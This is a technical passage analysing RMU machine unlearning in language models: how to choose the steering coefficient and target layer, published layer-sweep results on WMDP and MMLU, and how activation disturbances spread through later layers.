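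Evidence on whether settings transfer to other models is mixed. Atil and colleagues compared RMU and Adaptive RMU on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They combined forgetting and retained ability into one score, which is 0 when MMLU falls to chance. On Mistral-7B, the score rose from 0.28 for the original model to 0.40 after RMU, and fell to 0.00 after Adaptive RMU. On Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B, both methods stayed within 0.01 of the original model. On Llama3.1-8B, RMU made no difference and Adaptive RMU raised the score from 0.29 to 0.32. Adaptive RMU scales the target by the activation length, but it evidently still needs tuning for each model.

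A small experiment supports scaling c to the activations at a deep layer. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught small models the birth cities of invented people and then tried to remove some of those facts. He applied the loss three quarters of the way up the model and set c to 3.5 times the mean activation length. On Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, this reduced accuracy on the targeted facts to 14.9% (guessing among the 12 cities gives 8.3%) and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 19.5%. Both figures are just inside the limits Kaleem had set in advance, 15% and 20%. RMU needed 1,000 steps to meet them, after a first run of 600 steps failed. The same recipe failed on GPT-2 Small.

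### Other ways to take length out of the loss

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant called Random Steering Vector. Its target is the original activation plus a random vector of length c, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so the vector's entries can be negative or positive. The starting loss is c² for every token, whatever the activation's length, and reducing it does not require the remainder to shrink. In the worked example, both activations would start with a loss of 42. But a shift of 6.5 would be a small disturbance to a vector of length 30, so c would still have to grow with depth.

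Atil and colleagues replace the squared distance with a loss of 1 minus the cosine between the activation and the target. Scaling a vector doesn't change its direction, so the coefficient cancels out and no longer needs to be set. The cosine loss also removes the pressure to shrink long activations, since a long vector can satisfy the loss by growing along **u**. But it also removes the pressure to lengthen short activations, and Li and colleagues thought that pressure was the source of RMU's effect. Atil and colleagues' method, which also learns α during training, scored best on three of the four models but fell to 0.00 on Llama3.1-8B. Because they changed the loss and the way α is set at the same time, the results do not isolate the effect of the cosine loss.

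### Coefficients at the same layer in other studies

If activation length determined the best c, studies that trained the same layers of the same model should have arrived at similar values. They did not. *REVS* (2024), a paper on removing private strings such as email addresses, used RMU as a baseline with ℓ = 7. *CRISP* (2025) introduces a method based on sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features. It tested 200 RMU configurations with layers 5 to 7 fixed. Their chosen coefficients were:

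| Study | Model | Text to forget | Chosen c |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REVS* | Llama-3-8B | social security numbers | 1 |
| *REVS* | Llama-3-8B | email addresses | 1,000 |
| *REVS* | GPT-J-6B | social security numbers | 1,000 |
| *REVS* | GPT-J-6B | email addresses | 0.16 |
| *CRISP* | Gemma-2-2B | biology | 1,000 |
| *CRISP* | Gemma-2-2B | cybersecurity | 100 |
| *CRISP* | Llama-3.1-8B | biology | 30 |
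| *CRISP* | Llama-3.1-8B | cybersecurity | 100 |

Activation lengths at one layer of Llama-3-8B are very unlikely to differ a thousandfold between two kinds of private data. The wide range in c probably arises because the searches also varied α and the learning rate. When the target is much too far away for training to reach, c mainly sets how strongly the forget term pushes against the retain term, so raising c and α together changes little. In the two *REVS* runs on Llama-3-8B, α rose from 1 to 1,000 along with c. The GPT-J runs do not fit this pattern, since α was 100 for the larger c and 329 for the smaller. *REVS* also modified RMU to act on a single sensitive token, so its values may not carry over to whole passages.

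The activation length is therefore best used to find the lower end of the range for c, and experiments are needed to determine the rest.

Several recent studies search c and ℓ jointly. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) combined seven values of c, from 0.5 to 100, with layers 6, 11 and 16 of a Llama-type model of about 1 billion parameters. *Open-MMUnlearning* used the same three layers with c at 1, 10 and 100. A joint grid avoids the main fault of a fixed-c sweep, but both studies try the same coefficients at every layer. If activations are ten times longer at the last layer tested than at the first, a coefficient five times the activation length at the first layer is only half the length at the last. A grid set in multiples of the activation length measured at each layer would cover every layer evenly.

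### Choosing both from measured lengths

The following procedure puts these results in order. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Measure the lengths.** Run the original model on a few hundred forget passages, cut to the length used in training, and record the length of each token's activation at the output of every candidate layer. Take the median for each layer.

2. **Look for extreme positions.** In GPT-2 Small, Kaleem found that the first token's activation had a length of about 3,000, against about 87 elsewhere. Because the loss squares distances, one such position accounts for over 99% of the total squared length in a ten-token prompt, and about 70% in a passage of 512 tokens. His first run spent almost all of its update on moving that position, and the model forgot nothing. Leave such positions out of both the median and the forget loss.

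3. **Set c separately for each layer.** Choose about five layers between a tenth and three quarters of the way up the model, and at each one try 2, 3, 5 and 10 times the median length. If the median were 3 at one layer and 30 at another (illustrative numbers), a multiple of 5 would give c = 15 and c = 150.

4. **Start with one value of α for all layers.** Lengthening the activations and c by the same factor multiplies both terms of the loss by the square of that factor, so longer activations are not in themselves a reason to change α. The best value does differ between models, as Atil and colleagues found. *Forget What Comes Next* tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,200 on biology, which is a sensible range for a second pass at the most promising layers.

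5. **Log p, q and the drift on retain text.** If p is still rising when training ends, run for longer before changing c, since a longer target needs larger weight changes. If p reaches c but the model still answers the forget questions, the target is probably too short compared with q, and a larger multiple is worth trying. If p stalls far below c while the retain activations drift (the sign of shared neurons), another layer may work better.

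6. **Compare layers at their own best settings.** Plot forgetting against MMLU for every run and compare the best trade-offs that each layer reaches. *Forget What Comes Next* judges methods this way because picking a single configuration can change which one looks best.

The search in step 3 takes 20 runs. On Zephyr-7B, *Forget What Comes Next* reports about 12 minutes of training and 10 minutes of evaluation per RMU run on two A100 GPUs, so all 20 would take a little over seven hours.

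## Reading the published layer sweeps

Layer sweeps with Adaptive RMU are better evidence about depth than sweeps with fixed c, whose results mostly track activation length. Dang and colleagues also ran Adaptive RMU at every target layer from 3 to 31 on Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers. They kept their Zephyr-7B settings, including β = 5.

### Three models, layer by layer

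Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Cyber and MMLU, in percent. Guessing scores about 25 on all three.

| Target layer ℓ | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 41.1 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 43.9 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 44.1 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 40.7 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 32.5 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 42.1 / 54.5 |
| 4 | 49.9 / 40.5 / 57.7 | 45.3 / 25.5 / 60.2 | 28.9 / 41.9 / 57.2 |
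| 5 | 35.2 / 37.7 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 24.5 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 24.8 / 54.9 |
| 6 | 27.8 / 28.1 / 51.4 | 27.8 / 27.6 / 60.7 | 27.5 / 26.8 / 55.8 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 25.5 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 26.8 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 39.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 27.3 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 26.6 / 47.3 |
| 9 | 26.2 / 25.6 / 56.8 | 36.0 / 26.3 / 59.6 | 25.7 / 26.4 / 53.0 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 23.9 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 32.5 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 26.7 / 47.4 |
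| 11 | 27.4 / 26.1 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 32.3 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 25.7 / 35.1 |
| 12 | 27.1 / 23.6 / 49.3 | 62.8 / 34.1 / 61.5 | 31.4 / 26.5 / 54.5 |
| 13 | 26.0 / 24.3 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 35.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 25.8 / 55.9 |
| 14 | 25.4 / 24.2 / 55.6 | 59.6 / 29.9 / 61.8 | 35.6 / 31.6 / 51.5 |
| 15 | 27.2 / 24.0 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 28.3 / 60.9 | 25.4 / 26.7 / 44.9 |
| 16 | 34.8 / 25.5 / 53.3 | 41.4 / 27.8 / 61.1 | 35.0 / 27.9 / 57.3 |
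| 17 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 28.0 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 27.5 / 56.7 |
| 18 | 32.2 / 24.4 / 52.1 | 35.2 / 33.5 / 61.3 | 56.4 / 38.9 / 56.8 |
| 19 | 27.1 / 24.3 / 56.7 | 41.1 / 28.6 / 61.3 | 38.4 / 26.5 / 56.2 |
| 20 | 31.9 / 24.5 / 58.2 | 60.8 / 39.0 / 61.9 | 45.7 / 26.7 / 57.6 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 26.7 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 28.6 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 26.6 / 58.1 |
| 22 | 53.4 / 29.8 / 59.4 | 59.3 / 31.7 / 61.7 | 52.0 / 27.4 / 58.3 |
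| 23 | 50.4 / 33.9 / 59.6 | 54.6 / 35.5 / 61.2 | 52.4 / 27.7 / 58.1 |
| 24 | 53.2 / 36.2 / 59.7 | 56.7 / 36.9 / 61.5 | 61.1 / 38.9 / 58.2 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 34.3 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 45.5 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 43.9 / 58.6 |
| 26 | 46.0 / 34.6 / 59.7 | 62.2 / 44.8 / 61.7 | 62.2 / 43.4 / 58.7 |
| 27 | 39.0 / 31.4 / 59.4 | 70.0 / 44.4 / 62.0 | 63.2 / 43.7 / 58.6 |
| 28 | 42.5 / 30.4 / 59.4 | 69.9 / 43.5 / 61.9 | 66.3 / 43.8 / 58.7 |
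| 29 | 41.6 / 39.6 / 59.5 | 69.9 / 44.4 / 61.5 | 61.9 / 44.0 / 58.4 |
| 30 | 40.5 / 40.8 / 59.7 | 67.0 / 43.6 / 61.5 | 61.0 / 42.5 / 58.3 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 40.6 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 43.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 43.4 / 58.2 |

The last layers are poor targets in all three models. The biology score falls by less than 10 points when RMU targets layer 25 or later in Llama-3-8B, or layer 24 or later in Mistral-7B. In Yi-6B, the score still falls somewhat at layer 30 but not at layer 31. At earlier layers, the scores vary too erratically to fit a smooth curve.

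Each model has at least one layer where unlearning fails even though it works at the layers on either side. In Yi-6B, the biology score is 63.3% at layer 8, compared with 26.1% at layer 7 and 26.2% at layer 9. Llama-3-8B has a similar failure at layer 20 and Mistral-7B at layer 18. Sampling error on 1,273 questions is at most about 1.4 points, so it cannot explain the 37-point gap in Yi-6B.

The weights of a single layer probably don't explain the failure either. The failed run in Yi-6B trained layers 6, 7 and 8, but each of these layers was also trained in one of the successful neighboring runs, which covered layers 5 to 7 and 7 to 9. More likely, unlearning had barely started when the run ended. Li and colleagues saw activation lengths in Yi-34B rise sharply only after about 200 steps, and a run in which the rise came too late would leave the model almost unchanged. Yi-6B's MMLU score at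 layer 8, 59.9% against an original 60.0%, fits this explanation. Repeating the run with other random seeds would test it, but Dang and colleagues give one score per layer and mention no repeats. An isolated failure in the table may therefore be due to chance rather than a property of the layer.

Llama-3-8B's failure at layers 10 to 13 is harder to put down to luck, because four neighbouring runs share it. The biology score stays between 62.8% and 65.2%, while the cybersecurity score loses about half of its margin above chance. Forgetting partly returns at later layers, where the biology score falls to between 35% and 45% at layers 15 to 19 and to 33.7% at layer 21, although the run at layer 20 fails.

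Applying RMU at layer 11 of Mistral-7B brings its WMDP scores near chance, at 27.6% and 25.7%, but also lowers MMLU from 58.7% to 35.1%. The model loses 70% of its MMLU score above chance. MMLU is 47.4% at layer 10 and 54.5% at layer 12. Yi-6B also loses more than 10 points of MMLU at layers 11, 12, 15 and 17, while Llama-3-8B loses at most 2.4 points at any layer in the sweep.

These patterns suggest that β = 5 is too small for the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and too large for several layers of Mistral-7B. A target five times as long as the activation may also disturb some layers more than others, since Dang and colleagues found that deeper layers are less sensitive to added noise. The published scores all use β = 5, so the sweeps do not compare each layer at its best setting.

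RMU at a given layer can affect biology and cybersecurity differently. At layers 3 and 4, it removes biology knowledge from Mistral-7B but barely lowers the model's cybersecurity score. At layer 4, Llama-3-8B shows the reverse pattern, scoring 25.5% on cybersecurity and 45.3% on biology. The right layer may therefore depend on whether the goal is to remove one subject or both.

### Choosing a layer from the table

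One simple rule is to discard every layer where MMLU drops by more than a set cap, then choose the remaining layer with the lowest average of the two WMDP scores.

For Yi-6B with a cap of 2 points, MMLU must stay at 58.0% or higher. Layers 3, 5, 8 and 20 to 31 meet this limit. Layer 20 has the lowest average WMDP score, (31.9 + 24.5)/2 = 28.2, and layer 21 is next at 33.9. Raising the cap to 5 points also admits layers 4, 7, 9, 13, 14 and 19, and layer 14 becomes the choice, with an average of 24.8. The table below gives the choices for all three models, with the average WMDP score in brackets.

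| Largest MMLU loss allowed | Llama-3-8B | Yi-6B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | layer 17 (31.8) | layer 21 (33.9) | layer 21 (34.3) |
| 2 points | layer 6 (27.7) | layer 20 (28.2) | layer 17 (27.5) |
| 5 points | layer 5 (26.4) | layer 14 (24.8) | layer 5 (26.2) |

In every model, the chosen layer is earlier when the cap on lost general ability is looser. Targeting an early layer causes more forgetting but also reduces general ability more, so a developer who can accept only a small loss ends up targeting a middle layer, with weaker forgetting.

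Some of these choices depend on small differences. Layer 17 in Mistral-7B has an MMLU score of 56.7%, exactly 2.0 points below the original. Sampling error on a test of MMLU's size is about 0.4 points, and a cap of 1.9 would move the choice to layer 16, with an average of 31.5. Under the 5-point cap in Yi-6B, layers 7, 9, 13 and 19 are all within about 1 point of layer 14. All five are at the level of guessing, so a score of 24.8% does not mean more forgetting than one of 25.2%.

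A more sensible rule would be to accept any layer that averages 27 or lower, then take the one with the highest MMLU. This gives layer 5 for Llama-3-8B, 13 for Yi-6B and 7 for Mistral-7B. Compared with the 5-point cap, it recovers 1.4 points of MMLU in Yi-6B and 0.8 in Mistral-7B, with no loss of forgetting that the test can detect.

Dang and colleagues see a clear trend in these sweeps toward more effective unlearning at early layers. Averages over three ranges of layers support part of that claim. Each cell below gives the mean WMDP score, with the mean drop in MMLU score in brackets.

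| Model | Layers 3–10 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4 (1.7) | 41.4 (0.6) | 51.2 (0.4) |
| Yi-6B | 36.4 (3.1) | 26.8 (7.7) | 40.5 (0.4) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 (5.5) | 32.2 (6.1) | 48.7 (0.3) |

Layers 21 to 31 are the worst range for forgetting in every model, so the claim holds for late layers, but it doesn't hold as a ranking of early against middle layers. Yi-6B forgets best in the middle range, though it loses a lot of MMLU accuracy there, and when the MMLU loss is capped at 2 points, both Yi-6B and Mistral-7B do best in the second half of the network. Targeting layer 3 or 4 leaves accuracy on at least one subject well above chance in all three models, so a target can also be too early.

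Unlearning at layer 7 works well across models. The average WMDP score is 28.1% or lower in all three models and in Zephyr-7B, and MMLU falls by between 2.0 and 3.5 points. No other layer in the table above does as well in all three. For example, layer 9 lowers Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 5.7 points, and layer 6 lowers Yi-6B's by 8.6. So layer 7, which Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B, is a reasonable first guess for other models of about this size, though the table gives no reason to expect it to be the best.

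The layer sweeps use four-option questions to measure both unlearning and, through MMLU, retained knowledge. A model can fail these questions because it no longer knows the answer, or because the disturbance to its activations keeps it from reading the question or matching an option to its letter. Neither test measures whether the model still writes fluent text about subjects near the forbidden ones.

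### What a closer retain set does

Dang and colleagues repeated the sweep on Zephyr-7B, changing only the retain data, from Wikitext to the biology and cybersecurity retain sets that Li and colleagues had assembled and set aside. Unlearning then failed at almost every layer. From layer 11 on, the biology score stayed at or above 62.0%, compared with 63.7% in the original model, and the MMLU score hardly changed.

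The exceptions are layers 6 and 10, where both WMDP scores fell below 30%, but MMLU also fell, from 58.1% to 30.1% and 29.3% respectively. At layer 8, MMLU fell to 38.3% while biology was still at 49.9%, so the model lost general ability without forgetting biology. Layer 7 came closest to selective forgetting. Cybersecurity fell from 43.5% to 33.3%, more than halfway to chance, and MMLU was still at 57.6%, but biology stayed at 62.6%.

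Dang and colleagues blame the similarity between the forget and retain texts. In samples of 1,000 documents from each set, a biology retain passage shared on average 20.8% of its single tokens and 5.5% of its adjacent token pairs with a forget passage. For cybersecurity, the figures were 27.5% and 12.3%. Dang and colleagues give no figures for Wikitext, and common words such as "the" would produce some overlap between any two English texts, so it is unclear from these figures how unusual the similarity is.

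A more specific explanation is the size of α. Most neurons that respond to a paper on viral engineering probably also respond to one on ordinary virology, and at α = 1,200 the retain term keeps their activations from changing much. The result therefore shows that an α tuned for Wikitext does not carry over to a retain set closer to the forget set. A smaller α might work, but the sweep did not include one.

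The collapse at layers 6 and 10 may have a related cause. When the retain set contains only biology papers and GitHub text, the retain term no longer protects the neurons the model uses for law or history. If training could not separate the forget text from the retain text in any other way, it may have changed those neurons.

### What a different subject does

Dang and colleagues got much worse results with the same model, Zephyr-7B, the same method and the original retain set when they tried to remove knowledge of ordinary school and university subjects. They used forget sets for economics, law and physics and measured the rest of MMLU separately. They report one figure per layer for the rest of MMLU, so it is unclear whether they removed all three subjects from one model or combined results from three models.

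Eight layers (5 to 9, 11, 20 and 21) brought all three subjects to 30% or lower. At each of them, the rest of MMLU fell by at least 13 points:

| Target layer | Economics | Law | Physics | Rest of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | 55.6 | 38.5 | 58.9 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 28.8 | 39.3 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| 13 | 45.5 | 44.1 | 34.1 | 55.2 |
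| 19 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 26.9 | 57.7 |
| 21 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 21.6 | 30.3 |
| 25 | 48.4 | 54.4 | 29.6 | 58.1 |

Removing these subjects at layer 7 lowered accuracy on the rest of the test by 19.5 points, while removing biology and cybersecurity at the same layer had lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.1 points. The selection rule, applied to the three subjects' average, selects layer 25 under a 2-point cap and layer 13 under a 5-point cap. The average falls from 50.7% to 44.1% at layer 25 and to 41.2% at layer 13, so no layer within either cap produces much forgetting.

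Physics is a partial exception. Unlearning at layer 19 lowers the physics score to 26.9% and the score on the rest of MMLU by 1.2 points, but it leaves economics and law almost unchanged. Physics also had the least room to fall, since the original model scored only 38.5% on it.

Dang and colleagues call this outcome excessive unlearning and do not explain it. One plausible reason is that economics and law passages resemble the material behind the other MMLU subjects far more than virology papers or exploit code do. Neurons that respond to economics and law would then also respond to questions about history, business or politics. If so, a layer sweep on WMDP overstates how cleanly RMU removes a subject in general, and the best layer for hazardous knowledge may not be a good one for ordinary knowledge.

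Behaviours may not have a single best layer. Atil and colleagues found that RMU did little against toxic language. They trained linear classifiers for toxicity at several layers of Llama3.1-8B and compared the learned directions. Most pairs from different layers had a cosine below 0.5, and only the late layers were more alike. A push at a single layer would then act on only one of several representations of the behaviour. Atil and colleagues responded by training nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model.

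### A gradient study that recommends middle layers

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a different recommendation from Dang and colleagues. They took a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark and tried to make it forget 5% of them. They computed the RMU loss at layers 11, 22 and 33 by their count, with c set to 0, 1 and 5 at each layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 transformer layers, so their count probably includes the final normalisation step. Layers 11 and 22 would then be layers 10 and 21 when counting from zero.

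Their measure, the gradient effect or G-effect, estimates what each training step does to the model's performance on a given set of text. Let R be the model's prediction loss on that text and 𝓛 the unlearning loss. A small gradient step of size η on 𝓛 changes R by approximately

$$\Delta R \approx -\eta\,\nabla R^{\top}\nabla \mathcal{L}$$

The G-effect is the dot product ∇R·∇𝓛. When it is negative for a text, the unlearning step raises the prediction loss on that text. A good unlearning method should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and one of zero or above on everything else.

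Training was notably unstable at the deep layer. Layers 11 and 22 were both much better, but results at layer 11 also varied a lot with c, so Wang and colleagues suggest layer 22, the middle layer, as the default. They add that a badly chosen c can work against forgetting. At every layer, the G-effects on the forget set and on the remaining authors were similar, so forgetting came with comparable damage to knowledge that should have been kept.

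The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues tested no layer below their layer 11, so their "shallow" layer lies above layers 5 to 9, where Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B forget best. Their middle layer, 21 in zero-based numbering, is close to the choices for Yi-6B and Mistral-7B under a 2-point cap. Both studies warn against the last layers.

The remaining disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Wang and colleagues define RMU's objective as the forget term alone and examine retain terms separately, with another unlearning method. Their G-effect also covers the gradient of the whole model, whereas RMU normally trains three layers. Updating all the weights without a retain term will damage general ability at any depth. The values of c matter too. At c = 0 the target is the zero vector, so the loss only shrinks activations and the random direction has no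 effect. Because c stayed at 5 or below at every depth, the deep-layer runs probably had targets much shorter than the activations. Wang and colleagues suspect that large distances between original and target activations force very large weight updates.

TOFU and WMDP also differ in how the model learned the knowledge they test. It learned TOFU's facts in a short fine-tuning run on question-and-answer pairs, and the knowledge tested by WMDP in pretraining. No published experiment appears to separate the effect of this difference from the effects of the differences in loss and settings.

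When Wang and colleagues compared finished models, they added a different retain term, which keeps the model's output probabilities on other data close to the original. Their tuned RMU settings were layer 21 with c = 2 for Llama-2-7B and layer 9 with c = 4 for Phi-1.5, a smaller model. Layer 9 is about three eighths of the way up Phi-1.5's 24 layers, so their tuning did not always favour the same depth.

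The comparison used extraction strength, which measures how readily the model still reproduces the original answers. On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, RMU in Llama-2-7B reduced this score from 0.83 to 0.02 on the forget set, but also from 0.83 to 0.26 on the authors the model should have kept. Targeting a middle layer therefore did not protect the neighbouring facts. The 1% task can't be used to check this, because the published RMU extraction scores for Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

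### The SemEval-2025 sweep on OLMo

Dosajh and Sanghi recommended late layers after entering Adaptive RMU in the unlearning competition at SemEval-2025, part of an annual series of shared tasks in language processing. They finished fourth on the leaderboards for both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter models. The organisers had fine-tuned OLMo models to memorise invented stories, invented biographies with phone numbers and addresses, and real documents from the training data. For each kind, competitors received matching forget and retain sets.

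The final score was the plain average of three components. The task score combined 12 measures of how well the model forgot some documents and kept others, through a harmonic mean, which a single very low measure drags down. MMLU accuracy was another component. The last was a privacy score based on a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses the model's loss on a passage to guess whether the model trained on it. If AUC is the attacker's success rate on a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the score is

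$$1 - 2\,\lvert \text{AUC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

Six of the 14 windows that Dosajh and Sanghi tested in the 16-layer model show the main contrast:

| Layers updated | Task score | Privacy score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 8–10 | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
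| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

They chose layers 12 to 14 and concluded that later layers are better for removing facts such as phone numbers. Both the choice and the conclusion rest on the privacy score alone. On the task score, which measures forgetting and retention directly, layers 5 to 7 did best, and the late windows scored 0.07 to 0.10 lower. The sweep is also as uneven as those on larger models, with layers 10 to 12 getting less than half the task score of the windows on either side.

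The privacy score may favour late layers because targeting them makes the model forget less. The score penalises unusually high and unusually low loss on the forget set equally, since either gives the attacker a signal. If targeting an early layer turned forget passages into noise, their loss would rise far above that of unseen text and the score would be poor. Dosajh and Sanghi do not report the direction of the AUC, which would show whether this happened. A late layer is a defensible choice for a developer who wants to hide that a document was in the training data, but the privacy score is irrelevant to one who wants to remove a hazardous subject.

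MMLU scores don't help rank these windows, because all 14 fall between 22.9% and 26.5%, which is about what guessing would give. Dosajh and Sanghi do not state the 1-billion-parameter model's score before unlearning, so we cannot tell from the sweep whether every window destroyed its general ability or the model had little to begin with. They also replaced Wikitext with the competition's own retain set and report that RMU remained effective. Unlike the failed runs on Zephyr-7B, their runs changed the model's behaviour on the forget set.

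For the 7-billion-parameter model, they recommend layers 24 to 26 of 32, although limited computing power confined their experiments to the small model. The published components for their 7-billion entry are 0.387 for the task, 0.872 for privacy and 0.485 for MMLU. These average 0.581, but the published final score is 0.376. In the other rows of the comparison, the final score matches the average of the components. If the final score is right and the error is in the privacy component, that component should be about 0.256, and the privacy advantage that led them to choose late layers in the small model did not carry over to the larger one.

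## Following the disturbance through later layers

To see how a change at layer 7 makes a model fail, one can run the same prompt through the original model and the RMU model and compare the directions and lengths of their activations at every layer. Layer sweeps cannot show this because they record only the answers to test questions.

### Where the two models diverge

On a handful of hazardous prompts, the cosine between the last-token activations of the original Zephyr-7B and its released RMU version drops steeply at the input to layer 8, which is the output of the target layer. The RMU model's activation also becomes much longer there, and the two models' activations differ strongly from that point on.

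Layers 0 to 4 have the same weights in both models, so the activations match exactly up to the input of layer 5. RMU also changed layers 5 and 6, but the large difference appears only after layer 7. The comparison covers only a few prompts and one position in each, so it doesn't show how the disturbance varies along a prompt.

In Yi-34B, activation lengths on forget text rose sharply after about 200 training steps. Li and colleagues found that lengths on the biology and GitHub retain sets stayed close to those of the frozen copy, even though the loss never used these texts.

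Similar lengths are only weak evidence that the model is intact, since a vector can change direction without changing length. The biology retain set also leaves out the forbidden topics, so it is a weak test of closely related subjects. On MMLU's virology questions, Yi-34B's score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% after RMU.

### What the next layer reads

Layers 8 to 31 fail only because of the input they receive. Each layer normalises the residual stream before its attention and again before its MLP. In Zephyr-7B, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which always gives it a length of √4,096 = 64, then multiplies each entry by a constant learned in the original training. Layer 8 therefore responds to the direction of its input but not its length.

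If RMU adds a target vector of length 6.5 at right angles to an activation of length 3, the sum has length 7.16. Before unlearning, the original content reaches layer 8 with length 64. After unlearning, it arrives with length 26.8, or 42% of its usual strength, alongside an injected vector of length 58.1. If the original activation had length 30, adding the same vector would leave the content at 98% of its usual strength.

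Only the ratio of c to the original activation's length matters here. The table assumes that RMU adds the whole target vector at right angles to the original activation. The last column shows the cosine, after the push, between the activations of two tokens that were originally at right angles to each other.

| c, as a multiple of the original length | Strength of original content | Strength squared | Cosine between two tokens |
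|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 45% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.99 |

The squared figures matter for the MLP because a neuron's activity in Zephyr-7B is the product of two linear projections of the input, one of which first passes through a gate. When the gate is fully open, cutting both projections to 45% cuts their product to 20%. The injected vector also shifts each projection by the same amount at every position, so some neurons may switch on for every token in the passage while others stay off.

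Attention can no longer distinguish between positions. An attention head scores each earlier position by how well it matches the current position's query, then takes a weighted average of the content at those positions. When all the activations have cosines of 0.96 with one another, a head that normally attends to the name of a virus scores every position about equally. The weights also make little difference to the average, because the vectors being averaged are nearly identical.

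Activations at tokens before the first sign of the forbidden topic stay close to normal, because each activation depends only on the text up to that point. Later positions can still attend to these tokens.

The stream's greater length has a separate effect, because layers do not rescale their outputs to match the stream. If layer 8 adds a vector of its usual size to a stream of length 7.16 instead of 3, it turns the stream less than half as far as it normally would. Later layers may eventually write enough to outweigh the injected vector, but by then several layers have computed their outputs from distorted inputs. This would explain why Li and colleagues found that later layers process long activations poorly. The explanation is inferred from the architecture, and no published experiment appears to test it.

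### From similar vectors to repeated words

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every position held exactly c·**u** at the output of layer 7. Attention in layer 8 would average copies of one vector, with weights that add up to 1, and so return the same result everywhere. The MLP would then receive the same input at every position and give the same output. Word order would have no effect, because Zephyr-7B uses it only to set the attention weights. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the model would end with identical next-token scores at every position. If it always picked the highest-scoring token, it would repeat that token forever.

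The released model comes close to this on biology. Asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to the drug oseltamivir, it replies with the word "The" and long runs of blank lines. Asked about exploits on ARM processors, it replies with a string of unrelated common words. The variety of those words means positions still differ somewhat in the later layers. In both cases, the words the model has written become part of the hazardous context and receive the same push, so the model cannot use them to return to sensible text.

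### Replacement or addition

The cosine at layer 8 may drop either because training replaced the activation with c·**u** or because it added a long vector while preserving the original content. Replacement would bring q, the length of the component perpendicular to **u**, close to zero, while addition would leave it almost unchanged.

Dang and colleagues found cosines near 1 at larger values of c, but these are for passage averages and do not show that the tokens have lost their content. Averaging hides what is left at each token. Suppose that 100 tokens each keep a remainder of length 3, all at right angles to one another, under a push of 6.5. Each token has a cosine of 0.91 with **u**, but their average has a remainder of only 0.3 and a cosine of 0.999. Real remainders overlap, so the effect would be smaller.

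Other evidence is mixed. Removing the injected direction restores much of the model's fluency on hazardous prompts, so a good deal of content must survive. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, score barely above chance on the WMDP questions.

An experiment with a modified loss suggests that forgetting doesn't require replacing the original content. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, find the principal components of the activations on forget text, the directions along which those activations vary most. A few of these account for most of the variance. Their variant of RMU subtracts the leading components and the mean direction from each activation before computing the forget term. The loss then doesn't directly reward shrinking the largest part of the original content, but training still has to add c·**u**.

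On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RMU lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and the variant lowered it to 28.8%. On biology questions, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7% with ordinary RMU and to 28.0% with the variant. Forgetting therefore hardly depended on pressure to remove the main content. On the cybersecurity task, however, MMLU accuracy also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8% with ordinary RMU and to 49.3% with the variant, so some of the forgetting may be general damage.

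### The theory of random output scores

Dang and colleagues' theory of what happens at the output starts from full replacement, with every forget activation at layer ℓ equal to c·**u** + **ε**. The small random error **ε** has variance η in each entry. Let g stand for all the layers above ℓ, W for the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and J for the Jacobian of g at c·**u**, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. Then, to a first approximation,

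$$\text{logits} \approx W g(c\mathbf{u}) + W J\boldsymbol{\epsilon} \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(W g(c\mathbf{u}),\; \eta\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top}\right)$$

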